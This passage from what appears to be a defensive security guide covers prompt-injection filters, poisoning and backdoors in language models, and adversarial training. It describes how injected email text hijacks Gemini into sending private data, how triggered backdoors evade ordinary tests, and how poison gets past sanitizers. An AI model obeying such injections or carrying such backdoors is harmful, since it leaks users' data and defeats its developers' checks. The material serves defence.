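The attacks tested may explain these low success rates as much as the filters do. The most direct attack in AgentDojo succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-4o with no defence. The more successful attacks give explicit orders, which DataFilter and CommandSans learn to remove. Wang and colleagues tested phrasings absent from the training data, but several came from the same families of attack as the training examples.

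DataFilter's developers left out attacks that use optimisation to search for a successful wording, because they considered these harder to mount against closed models. They accept that the most sophisticated attacks might defeat DataFilter. Nasr and colleagues beat four other filter models in adaptive tests, which gives reason to expect the same of DataFilter.

An attacker may not need to write a command. A planted document could state, as though it were company policy, that suppliers receive copies of certain records, and an agent might act on this. *PARSE* (2026) notes that CommandSans has no known test against injections disguised as ordinary professional language. It also hypothesises that the filter might wrongly delete legal or financial wording such as "shall", but this has not been measured.

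A blue team should therefore test a removal filter on its own documents, using attacks that contain false claims as well as attacks that contain instructions. It should also check what the filter deletes from harmless documents, because an agent can complete a task even when the filter has removed an important clause from a contract.

### Updating a filter after a new attack

A team can update a filter soon after a new attack appears. Swanda and colleagues describe how Cisco does this, first with a quick rule and then with a better detector.

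Every night, Cisco's system collects new reports of attacks from research papers, security blogs and other sources. It scores them by the technique, the models at risk, the credibility of the source and the ease of the attack. Human analysts then review the most urgent reports. If an attack has a recognisable template, an analyst writes a rule to detect it in YARA, a tool originally made to identify malicious software. A rule can combine words and patterns, for example by requiring two phrases to occur together.

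A rule can protect users as soon as it passes its tests, but it works best against people who copy a published prompt. Anyone who rewrites the prompt may get past it. In the second stage, a program therefore generates training data by applying the attack technique to many different harmful requests, varying how it disguises them and producing conversations with several turns. The team can then train a detector on the whole family of attacks without waiting for hundreds of real examples.

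This produces more training examples from a few observed attacks, but the program can only vary the parts of the technique that its developers understand. If they miss the feature that makes the attack work, the detector may learn to recognise their template instead. To check for this, a red team can keep some real variants out of the training data and test the updated filter on them.

Speed also increases the risk of blocking legitimate users. Cisco tests each new rule on a collection of stored prompts and runs new versions alongside the current one before relying on them. By the rule of three from the previous section, a team must test a rule on about 30,000 harmless examples without a false alarm to be 95% confident that it flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless inputs. The test can run in minutes if the team has already collected the examples, which need to resemble its own users' requests.

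## Cleaning training data

A poisoned example that gets past a filter on training data can harm every user because it helps to shape the model's parameters, whereas an attack that gets past a filter on live inputs leaves the model unchanged for the next user. If the poisoned example helps to plant a backdoor, ordinary tests will probably miss it because they don't include the trigger.

The defender has some advantages, though. No user is waiting for a response, so a team can run slow checks on the whole dataset, and discarding a few harmless examples usually does little harm. The attacker also has to commit to an attack first, which is partly why Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". The hard part is deciding what to discard, and every method depends on an assumption about what poisoned data looks like.

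### Removing outliers

Outlier removal assumes that poisoned examples look unusual. A detector scores each example, and the team discards the highest-scoring ones (perhaps 5% of each class) and trains on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five detectors on linear classifiers.

| Detector | What it discards | What it assumes about poison |
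|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | Points far from the average of their class | It lies far from its class |
| Slab | Points far from that average along the line joining the two class averages | It is unusual in the direction that separates the classes |
| Loss | Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The model cannot fit it |
| Singular value decomposition | Points outside the few directions in which the data mostly vary | It does not share the main patterns of clean data |
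| Nearest neighbours | Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | It is isolated |

All five detectors learn what is normal from the dataset they are supposed to clean, including its poisoned points. Koh and colleagues got past the nearest-neighbour detector by placing poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbours. For the distance and slab detectors, they searched within the region those detectors allowed for the points that would do the most damage. They beat the loss detector by first choosing the faulty parameters they wanted the model to learn and then picking examples that those parameters fit well.

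With 3% poisoned data, a spam filter trained on the Enron emails saw its error rate rise from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's rose from 12% to 29%. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade these detectors, all failed to do so.

The attack barely affected a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Earlier work had proved that the distance and slab detectors together protect that dataset when the share of poison is low, so outlier removal can work if the classes are well separated. Koh and colleagues also gave the attacker a lot of help, including the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. They were trying to raise the overall error rate, which a team with a trustworthy test set would notice before release, whereas a backdoor does not raise that rate.

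### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for outliers inside a trained network instead of in the raw data. They consider backdoors planted with marked and mislabelled images, like the 2017 example described earlier. The network can fit the false labels most easily by relying on the mark, so its internal representation of the images exaggerates the mark. The defence has five steps:

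1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For every image xᵢ with a given label, record its representation R(xᵢ), a list of numbers from a late layer of the network, and compute the average R̄ for that label.
3. Find the direction v in which the representations vary most around R̄.
4. Give each image the score ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Discard the images with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and train again from scratch.

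The method assumes that clean and poisoned images form two groups that are far apart in the network's representation. Tran and colleagues prove that the two can be separated reliably if

‖μ_c − μ_p‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where μ_c and μ_p are the averages of the clean and poisoned groups, ε is the poisoned share, and σ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. If 10% of the images are poisoned, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart. At 1% the distance rises to about 24.5σ. The method can still work when the condition fails, but the guarantee is weakest for small amounts of poison, which may be all an attacker needs. The attacks on code models tested in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) succeeded every time with 1% poisoned data.

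Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 marked images to a class of 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The defence usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst of the main results, 57 of the 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. That is close to the 1.2% rate for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

The method requires a second full training run and a good estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It also sorts examples by label, but most text used to train language models has no labels.

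It can also fail completely when the two groups overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images that did not show the trigger. The defence was given the poisoned class and allowed to flag 135 images, more than the 100 that were poisoned, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Until recently, most researchers described poisoning of language models by the percentage of the training data that an attacker controls. A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including some of each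 size, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, were trained on half or double that amount per parameter. Each dataset also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity after the trigger, counting a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200.

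Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could realistically get 250 documents into a dataset, but few attackers could get 155,000 in.

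A developer therefore can't rely on a larger dataset to dilute the poison, and collecting more of the web gives attackers more places to put it. Screening still helps because it forces attackers to plant more documents. For 250 to survive, an attacker needs about 2,500 if the filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, and about 25,000 if it removes 99%. But those numbers don't grow with the dataset, so when the dataset doubles, the filter has to find the same number of poisoned documents in twice as much data.

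Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, however much clean data comes in between. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

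However, the 250 figure is specific to a simple backdoor. Its gibberish output is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker, and a perplexity filter like the one described in the previous section could probably have caught the poisoned documents. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic safety training, and earlier evidence on this is mixed. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

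### Checking where data came from

Teams use provenance checks to find out who supplied an example and whether anyone has changed it since, regardless of what the example looks like. The checks depend on poison arriving through sources the team can recognise as untrustworthy. They are worth making because, according to Anthropic's account of the 250-document study, an attacker's main difficulty is getting any material into the dataset. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poison by making the page longer.

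A useful record gives the source, collection date and checksum of each item. If a source turns out to be poisoned, the team can find everything that came from it. A checksum also reveals when the content at a web address has changed, for instance because an attacker has bought an expired domain. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, lists buying expired domains and publishing poisoned datasets in public repositories as attack methods. A checksum does not protect against the second method, because a dataset that was poisoned from the start will match its checksum.

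Reputable sources can also contain poisoned text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 700 million tokens, well over 1,000 times the amount in the 250 documents.

### When clean data makes poison work

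A team might test a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can wrongly clear a batch. The researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, all plain lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists made for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

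Extra training does not explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples leave the cause ambiguous. The task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, and the model finds it easier to link German with the task. Clean lists show that the task alone does not call for German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Their simple model of the effect gives the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out as

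L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples it is about 76%. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the formula explains the shape of the results better than their exact size.

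The effect also appeared in an experiment that involved neither German nor hidden signals in numbers. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests when instructed to. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a test that used only normal instructions would have missed the change.

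Clean data doesn't always have this effect. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German, and Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which clean data weakened an attack. Most of their experiments used small models and poisoned data they had made themselves, and they did not test pretraining. Still, a team checking whether a batch is safe should test it together with the data it will be mixed with.

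Reading the number lists would not have helped. Anthropic reports that a model can pass on traits through data that appears harmless, but only to a model built on the same base. More generally, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Attacks collected for retraining

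Blue teams create a poisoning risk when they collect attacks from users to retrain a model or update a filter. Attackers supply some of this data, so no provenance check can show that it is safe. Koh and colleagues point out that attacking a data-collection process can be as easy as opening a user account. They poisoned a spam filter, which is similar because it also learns from messages that outsiders send, but they did not study a blue team's collection of attacks.

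Suppose the company in the earlier example trains its upload filter on malicious files from the supplier portal, which receives about 10 a month, or 120 in a year. An outsider who uploads another 250 obvious attacks that year would supply about two-thirds of the collection. If all 250 contain the name of a rival supplier, the filter may learn to treat the name as a sign of an attack and block the rival's invoices. The outsider could also upload harmless files that share an unusual phrase. If the company uses unflagged uploads as its examples of safe files, the filter may learn to treat the phrase as a sign of safety, and the outsider can then add it to a real attack.

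The company's clean examples could make this worse. It is good practice to train a filter on both attacks and harmless files of the same kind, so that it learns the difference. But in experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the model also learned to respond to the trigger best when the clean data was closely matched. Matched examples are still worth using, but a phrase that appears only in the attacks or only in the harmless files is suspicious.

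The company can reduce the risk by controlling more of its training data. It can limit how many examples come from any one account, although an attacker can open several. It can have its own staff write the correct response to each attack, which stops outsiders from supplying harmful answers like those Souly and colleagues used in their fine-tuning experiment. It can also rewrite each attack in its own words, as Cisco does when it generates variants of a known technique, so that the outsider's chosen phrase never reaches the model. Clarke and colleagues similarly suggest removing templates and tags that identify a source before mixing data, but have not tested this.

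Before releasing the new filter, the team can list the words and phrases that are much more common in the new batch than in normal traffic, insert them into harmless files and real attacks, and compare the new filter's decisions with the old one's. If inserting a supplier's name changes the new filter's decisions, the team should discard the batch and return to a version trained before it arrived.

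## Adversarial training of classifiers

Filtering live inputs or training data leaves the classifier's own weaknesses in place. Adversarial training addresses those weaknesses by changing the model's parameters, and it has withstood attacks better than other defences for image classifiers.

### The worst case as a training goal

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each input with the largest loss an attacker could cause within distance ε:

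minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε ].

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, as set out in the first section, and the rest is ordinary training. If developers could bring this average close to zero, practically no permitted change to a training input would fool the model. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

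xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the size of each step, and Π moves any pixel that has strayed outside the permitted range back to the nearest allowed value. On CIFAR-10 they set ε to 8 brightness levels and took seven steps of 2 levels each. One training step then works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Shift each pixel by a random amount within ε, so that the attack doesn't always start from the same place.
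3. Hold θ fixed and take seven PGD steps to raise the loss on each image.
4. Hold the attacked images fixed and adjust θ to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.
5. Discard the attacked images, take the next batch and attack the updated model.

Changing θ also changes which attack is worst, so it isn't obvious that the fourth step should work. Danskin's theorem shows that, under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient calculated at the worst-case input also gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Deep networks don't meet those conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

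To investigate how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different inputs with nearly equal losses, and none found a much higher loss. The researchers conjectured that a model trained to resist PGD would resist any other attack that relies on gradients. This is evidence about what attackers are likely to find, not proof that no worse input exists.

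### Why the margin has to grow

A small linear classifier shows what this kind of training changes. Suppose its weights are (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and it labels an input positive if the score is above zero. The input (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) is a positive example and scores 0.08. An attacker who may change each feature by ε = 0.1 moves each one against the sign of its weight, to (0.1, 0.3, 0.1). This lowers the score by

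0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.1,

which takes it to −0.02, so the classifier gets the answer wrong. For ordinary purposes a positive example only has to score above 0, but to survive this attack it has to score above 0.1. In general the requirement is

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

Doubling all the weights doesn't help, because it doubles both sides. Training has to change their proportions.

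A training step on a positive example adds a multiple of the input to the weights. In the table, this multiple is 0.5 for both kinds of training, so the ordinary step adds half of the original input and the adversarial step adds half of the attacked input.

| | Weights | Score without attack | Most the attacker can subtract | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
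| After an ordinary step | (0.6, −0.2, 0.3) | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| After an adversarial step | (0.55, −0.15, 0.25) | 0.13 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Either step is enough to classify this input correctly. The adversarial step leaves the classifier less open to attack than the ordinary step does, but gives a slightly lower score on the clean input. These differences add up over many steps.

Real data also contain examples of different classes that lie close together, and a boundary that stays away from all of them has to be more complicated. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could not learn such a boundary. The smallest assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD, although they were accurate with ordinary training. Larger networks did better on both clean and attacked images.

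### How robust are the best models?

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, to find out which defences work. They test each model with AutoAttack, the standard collection of four attacks. They also accept results from attacks designed for a particular model, and rank each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it. The CIFAR-10 figures below date from April 2026 and the ImageNet figures from May. ImageNet's photographs are larger than CIFAR-10's and fall into 1,000 classes.

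| Dataset and permitted change per pixel | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader: WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' model | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader: MIMIR Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.0% |

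The 2017 model's robust accuracy was originally measured at 45.8% with a 20-step PGD attack, and years of stronger attacks have lowered that figure by less than two points. By contrast, correcting the gradients alone lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by over 20 points. Still, even the current CIFAR-10 leader can be fooled on about a fifth of the images it normally classifies correctly.

PGD alone is not a sufficient test of robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) ran PGD and AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For eleven models from the leaderboard, 100 steps of PGD gave robust accuracies 2 to 6 points higher than AutoAttack did. The AutoAttack results were within about two points of the leaderboard's official figures, which gives those figures some support.

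AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, a CIFAR-10 model that adds an operation to the current leader, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that operation lowered the score to 73.10%, and RobustBench now ranks MeanSparse second. Another entry, whose network includes a differential equation, fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Croce and colleagues generally accept a model onto the leaderboard only if it has usable gradients, involves no randomness and does not run an optimisation for each input, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. This excludes diffusion purifiers, so the leaderboard can't show whether purification or adversarial training works better. Models with mathematical guarantees are allowed, but these can be less accurate. One such model has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and classifies only 44.73% of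 unaltered images correctly.

### The apparent ceiling

The CIFAR-10 leader comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who wanted to know whether larger models and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect synthetic images it reduces to

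L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where L is a loss that mixes clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains. Converted into accuracy, the formula predicts that robustness levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

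Some of the remaining error may come from invalid test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had left no recognisable object or had produced a convincing picture of something else. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The human study provides limited evidence because it had only three participants, all from the research team. But it suggests that a change of 8 levels can alter what a picture only 32 pixels wide shows, making the original label wrong.

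The top of these leaderboards has hardly changed since 2024. The same model still led on CIFAR-10 in April 2026, and the ImageNet leader is only 0.12 points ahead of a model first described in February 2023. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in July and found none published after 2024. The leaderboard covers only submitted models, so better ones may exist. The predicted ceiling also assumes the training methods of 2024, and a better method could change the constants.

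### What the extra robustness costs

Generating the attacks takes most of the computing time. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training their best model also required 300 million synthetic images, although CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images.

Adversarial training takes less computation if each attack is a single step of the fast gradient sign method, but it can then fail without ordinary tests showing it. Mądry and colleagues found that with a large ε, a single-step attack produces such a narrow set of examples that the network learns to recognise those and remains defenceless against PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an example on CIFAR-10. With ε at 12/255, two models trained on single-step attacks kept clean accuracies of 80% and 62%, but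 their robust accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. A team that tested these models only with the attack used in training could easily think they were secure. Two improved single-step methods reached robust accuracies of 30% and 32%.

Training a classifier for too long reduces its robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first reduction in the learning rate and then drops significantly as training continues. Developers can limit this loss by saving the model at intervals, testing each saved copy against attacks on images kept out of training, and releasing the most robust one.

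The leaderboard table can hide the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. On ImageNet the robust leader appears to beat the ordinary model, but it has a newer and much larger design. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images. In about half of the comparisons, none of them on ImageNet, Bunzel used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one.

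Whether this is a good bargain depends on how common attacks are. The average CIFAR-10 entry gets 53% of attacked images right, and an ordinary model gets practically none. If q is the share of inputs that are attacks, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when

0.534q > 0.076(1 − q),

which means that attacks must exceed about 12% of inputs. Few services face that many. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.14%. A blue team therefore needs a rough estimate of both quantities before it recommends adversarial training.

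### Changes outside the chosen distance

The model learns to resist the changes it meets in training, so the choice of distance matters a great deal. Croce and colleagues give an example in which they added heavy fog to CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three models trained against small pixel changes managed between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog lowers the contrast across a whole picture, which goes far beyond 8 levels per pixel. (Across all the kinds of corruption they test, they say adversarial training does help on average.)

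Deliberate attacks can exploit the same gap, as the DiffPure experiments showed with slightly bent images. The crops and blurs in the phishing study also aren't limited to a small change per pixel. A team building a phishing detector would gain more from training on such edits than from improving its score at 8/255.

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) similarly warns that training on examples from one type of attack can lead a model to overfit to that type. The natural remedy is to include several types in training, though each one requires more computation.

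### A harder test: malware

Malware detectors are a more realistic test than small images, because real attackers have an obvious reason to evade them. The min-max objective can also be applied to them without a distance ε. An altered program must still run, so Lucas, Pai and colleagues (*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, 2023) searched for the worst case among edits designed to preserve what a program does. Their main detector was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes.

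The researchers trained the detector against three attacks. One replaces instructions with equivalent ones. Another moves code to a different place and fills the gap with instructions that have no effect. The third adds bytes to the end of the file. All three use the detector's gradients to choose edits that make the program look harmless. For comparison, they also trained detectors on random edits of the same kinds.

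| Attack | Success against original detector | After training on random edits | After training on edits aimed at the current detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving code | 90% | 78% | 13% |
| Replacing instructions | 26% | 26% | 6% |
| Adding bytes | 84% | 79% | 30% |

The best configuration reduced the success of moving code further, to 5%. These are strong results, since the attackers had white-box access and up to 200 rounds per program, compared with a handful in most of the training. The test used only 100 malicious programs, however, all of a type that the attack tools could handle. (The detector trained on random replacements also had less than half the usual training, because those edits took so long to produce.)

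Generating attacks took so long that the project was nearly impossible. In earlier work, replacing instructions had taken 4,424 seconds per program. One pass through the training data required 220,000 attacked programs, which at that rate would have taken about 31 years of computing. Lucas and colleagues limited each training attack to a few rounds, made the code up to 16 times faster and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes. A pass then took between one and ten days. Even a single round of moving code in training reduced that attack's success from 90% to 30%. Ten rounds reduced it to 9% but took over three times as long.

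Training on larger edits did not always improve the detector. The original detector caught 96% of malware at a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless program in 1,000. After training on programs whose code had been moved, it still caught at least 95%. But when the researchers trained it on files with added bytes amounting to 1%, 3% and 5% of each file, detection fell to 17% and attacks became more successful. Training with only the 1% additions gave some protection against the larger ones too.

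Protection carried over between attacks to some extent. Ten rounds of training on moved code also made the other two attacks noticeably less successful, and a detector trained on three kinds of attack came close to the best result against each. This is encouraging for a blue team that doesn't know which method an attacker will choose, but the test included only attacks from known families.

The 2023 experiments also tested Greedy training, which changes the most influential bytes without keeping the program working. It gave some protection against all three attacks. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, returned to it because it is much faster, though the earlier version had been far less effective. They also found measurements that can identify the most robust detector in a group using 20% to 50% of the computation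 otherwise needed.

### Fresh attacks and stored attacks

A blue team can add the red team's successful attacks to the training data, with correct labels, and retrain the classifier. This takes less compute than adversarial training because the attacks already exist, but it protects the classifier much less, as the linear classifier shows.

The stored attack in that example is the input (0.1, 0.3, 0.1). Suppose that retraining produces the weights (0.5, 0.2, −0.3). The original input still scores 0.08. The stored attack now also scores 0.05 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.08, so it has no effect, and a test on stored attacks would show a complete repair. But the sizes of the weights still add up to 1, so an attacker can still lower the score by 0.1. A fresh attack, (0.1, 0.1, 0.3), scores −0.02, so the classifier is still vulnerable, but to a different input.

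In adversarial training, each new batch of attacks would find the detector's latest weakness, and the next update would reduce it. To keep the attacks current, Lucas and colleagues had each parallel process fetch the detector's latest parameters before it began an attack. Early in training, attacks often succeeded within a few rounds, but later they nearly always used all the rounds allowed. Attacks saved from the first day would soon have been too easy to teach the detector much.

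Mądry and colleagues make the same criticism of training on attacks borrowed from similar networks. Such training can help against transferred attacks but not against white-box PGD. The random edits in the malware experiment, though not stored attacks, were also not aimed at the current model. Training on randomly moved code lowered attack success by 12 points, compared with 77 points for training on aimed edits, which took at most about 20% longer to make.

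Stored attacks are still worth keeping because many attackers reuse published material, and it is embarrassing for a model to fail on last year's attack. A team can also use old attacks as starting points for new ones. For images, it might apply the red team's crop or blur, then search for the version that works best against the model's current parameters. Generating fresh attacks on language models, which have no simple ε, takes different methods.

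The team should also generate fresh attacks when it tests the retrained model. If every stored attack now fails but fresh ones succeed as often as before, the model has learned little beyond the red team's examples. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) optimise fresh attacks separately against the old and new models. They show that an update can lose robustness on some inputs even when average robustness improves.

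## Retraining language models and agents on attacks

Developers of language models also train on attacks, but they can't directly copy the min-max objective used for classifiers, because an email that hijacks an assistant may not be within a small distance ε of any harmless email. They have to choose which attacks to generate and decide what the model should have done instead.

### How text changes the problem

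Unlike a classifier, which fails by picking the wrong label, an agent fails by doing something harmful, such as sending a passport number to a stranger. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, count an attack on Google's Gemini as successful only if the model calls the right function with the right private data. If the model emails the attacker but writes "PLACEHOLDER" instead of the passport number, the attack fails. Success or failure alone doesn't show whether an automated attack is getting closer to its goal, so for one of their attacks the researchers measured how many characters separated the model's output from the intended function call.

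Language models also have far more possible outputs than classifiers. If a classifier with ten classes gives the correct one a probability of 95%, only 5% is left for the other nine. A language model that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers, so training it towards the right answer may have little effect on the probability of a particular wrong answer. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this is why earlier training methods, which showed the model only the desired answer, failed against stronger attacks.

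### One cycle at Google DeepMind

Shi and colleagues used a full cycle of attack and retraining to develop Gemini 2.5. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes this combination of automated red teaming and adversarial training as common industry practice.

1. **Find attacks.** The team generated thousands of conversations containing invented private data, each ending with a harmless request such as "summarise my last email". Three automated attackers then looked for text that, if planted in the email, would make the model send the data to a stranger. Actor-Critic used one model to propose injections and another to suggest improvements. Beam Search added random tokens and kept those that helped. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) developed the most promising attempts and dropped the others. A fourth method turned successful injections into thousands of variants.
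2. **Label the desired response.** To get a good response to each successful attack, the team added a warning to the prompt and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A second model helped them select answers that also did what the user had asked. Because these answers came from Gemini itself, training on them was less likely to damage its other abilities.
3. **Train.** The team fine-tuned the model on the attacks and good responses. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and so doesn't need a written response for each attack.
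4. **Test.** They used the email tool in training but kept the calendar tool for testing, along with separate conversations and private data. They also ran the attackers again on the new model.
5. **Release.** At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard. This shows that the finished model was competitive, but not how it would have scored without the attack training.

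### How much Gemini improved

The team first tried 1,799 prompts containing injections that they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The prompts used five tools absent from the training data. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5, but attackers succeeded much more often when they could adapt to Gemini 2.5. The table gives each attacker's success rate for stealing a passport number with the best injection it found.

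| Attacker | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 | Email tool, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which their table shows is a fall of 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. Much of the fall comes from Beam Search, whose random tokens make it the least natural of the three kinds of attack. For the two attacks that use ordinary language, the average fell only from 91% to 62%. TAP also needed no more queries than before, finding its best calendar injection in 2,160 queries, compared with 4,320 on Gemini 2.0.

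The calendar results suggest that the training carried over only partly to a new tool. Gemini 2.5 also differed from its predecessor in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. The researchers suspect that some attacks became easier because Gemini 2.5 follows instructions better, in which case the training helped more than the table suggests.

The team then combined retraining with a warning, placed after the untrusted text, that told the model not to reveal private information. Against TAP with the calendar tool, the warning alone held attack success to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, compared with 6.2% on the retrained Gemini 2.5 with the warning. The warning therefore provided most of the protection in this test, though it would inconvenience users who sometimes want to share private data. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it works better against their simple attacks,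 which require only one extra function call, than against attacks with several steps.

### Teaching a model which answer to prefer

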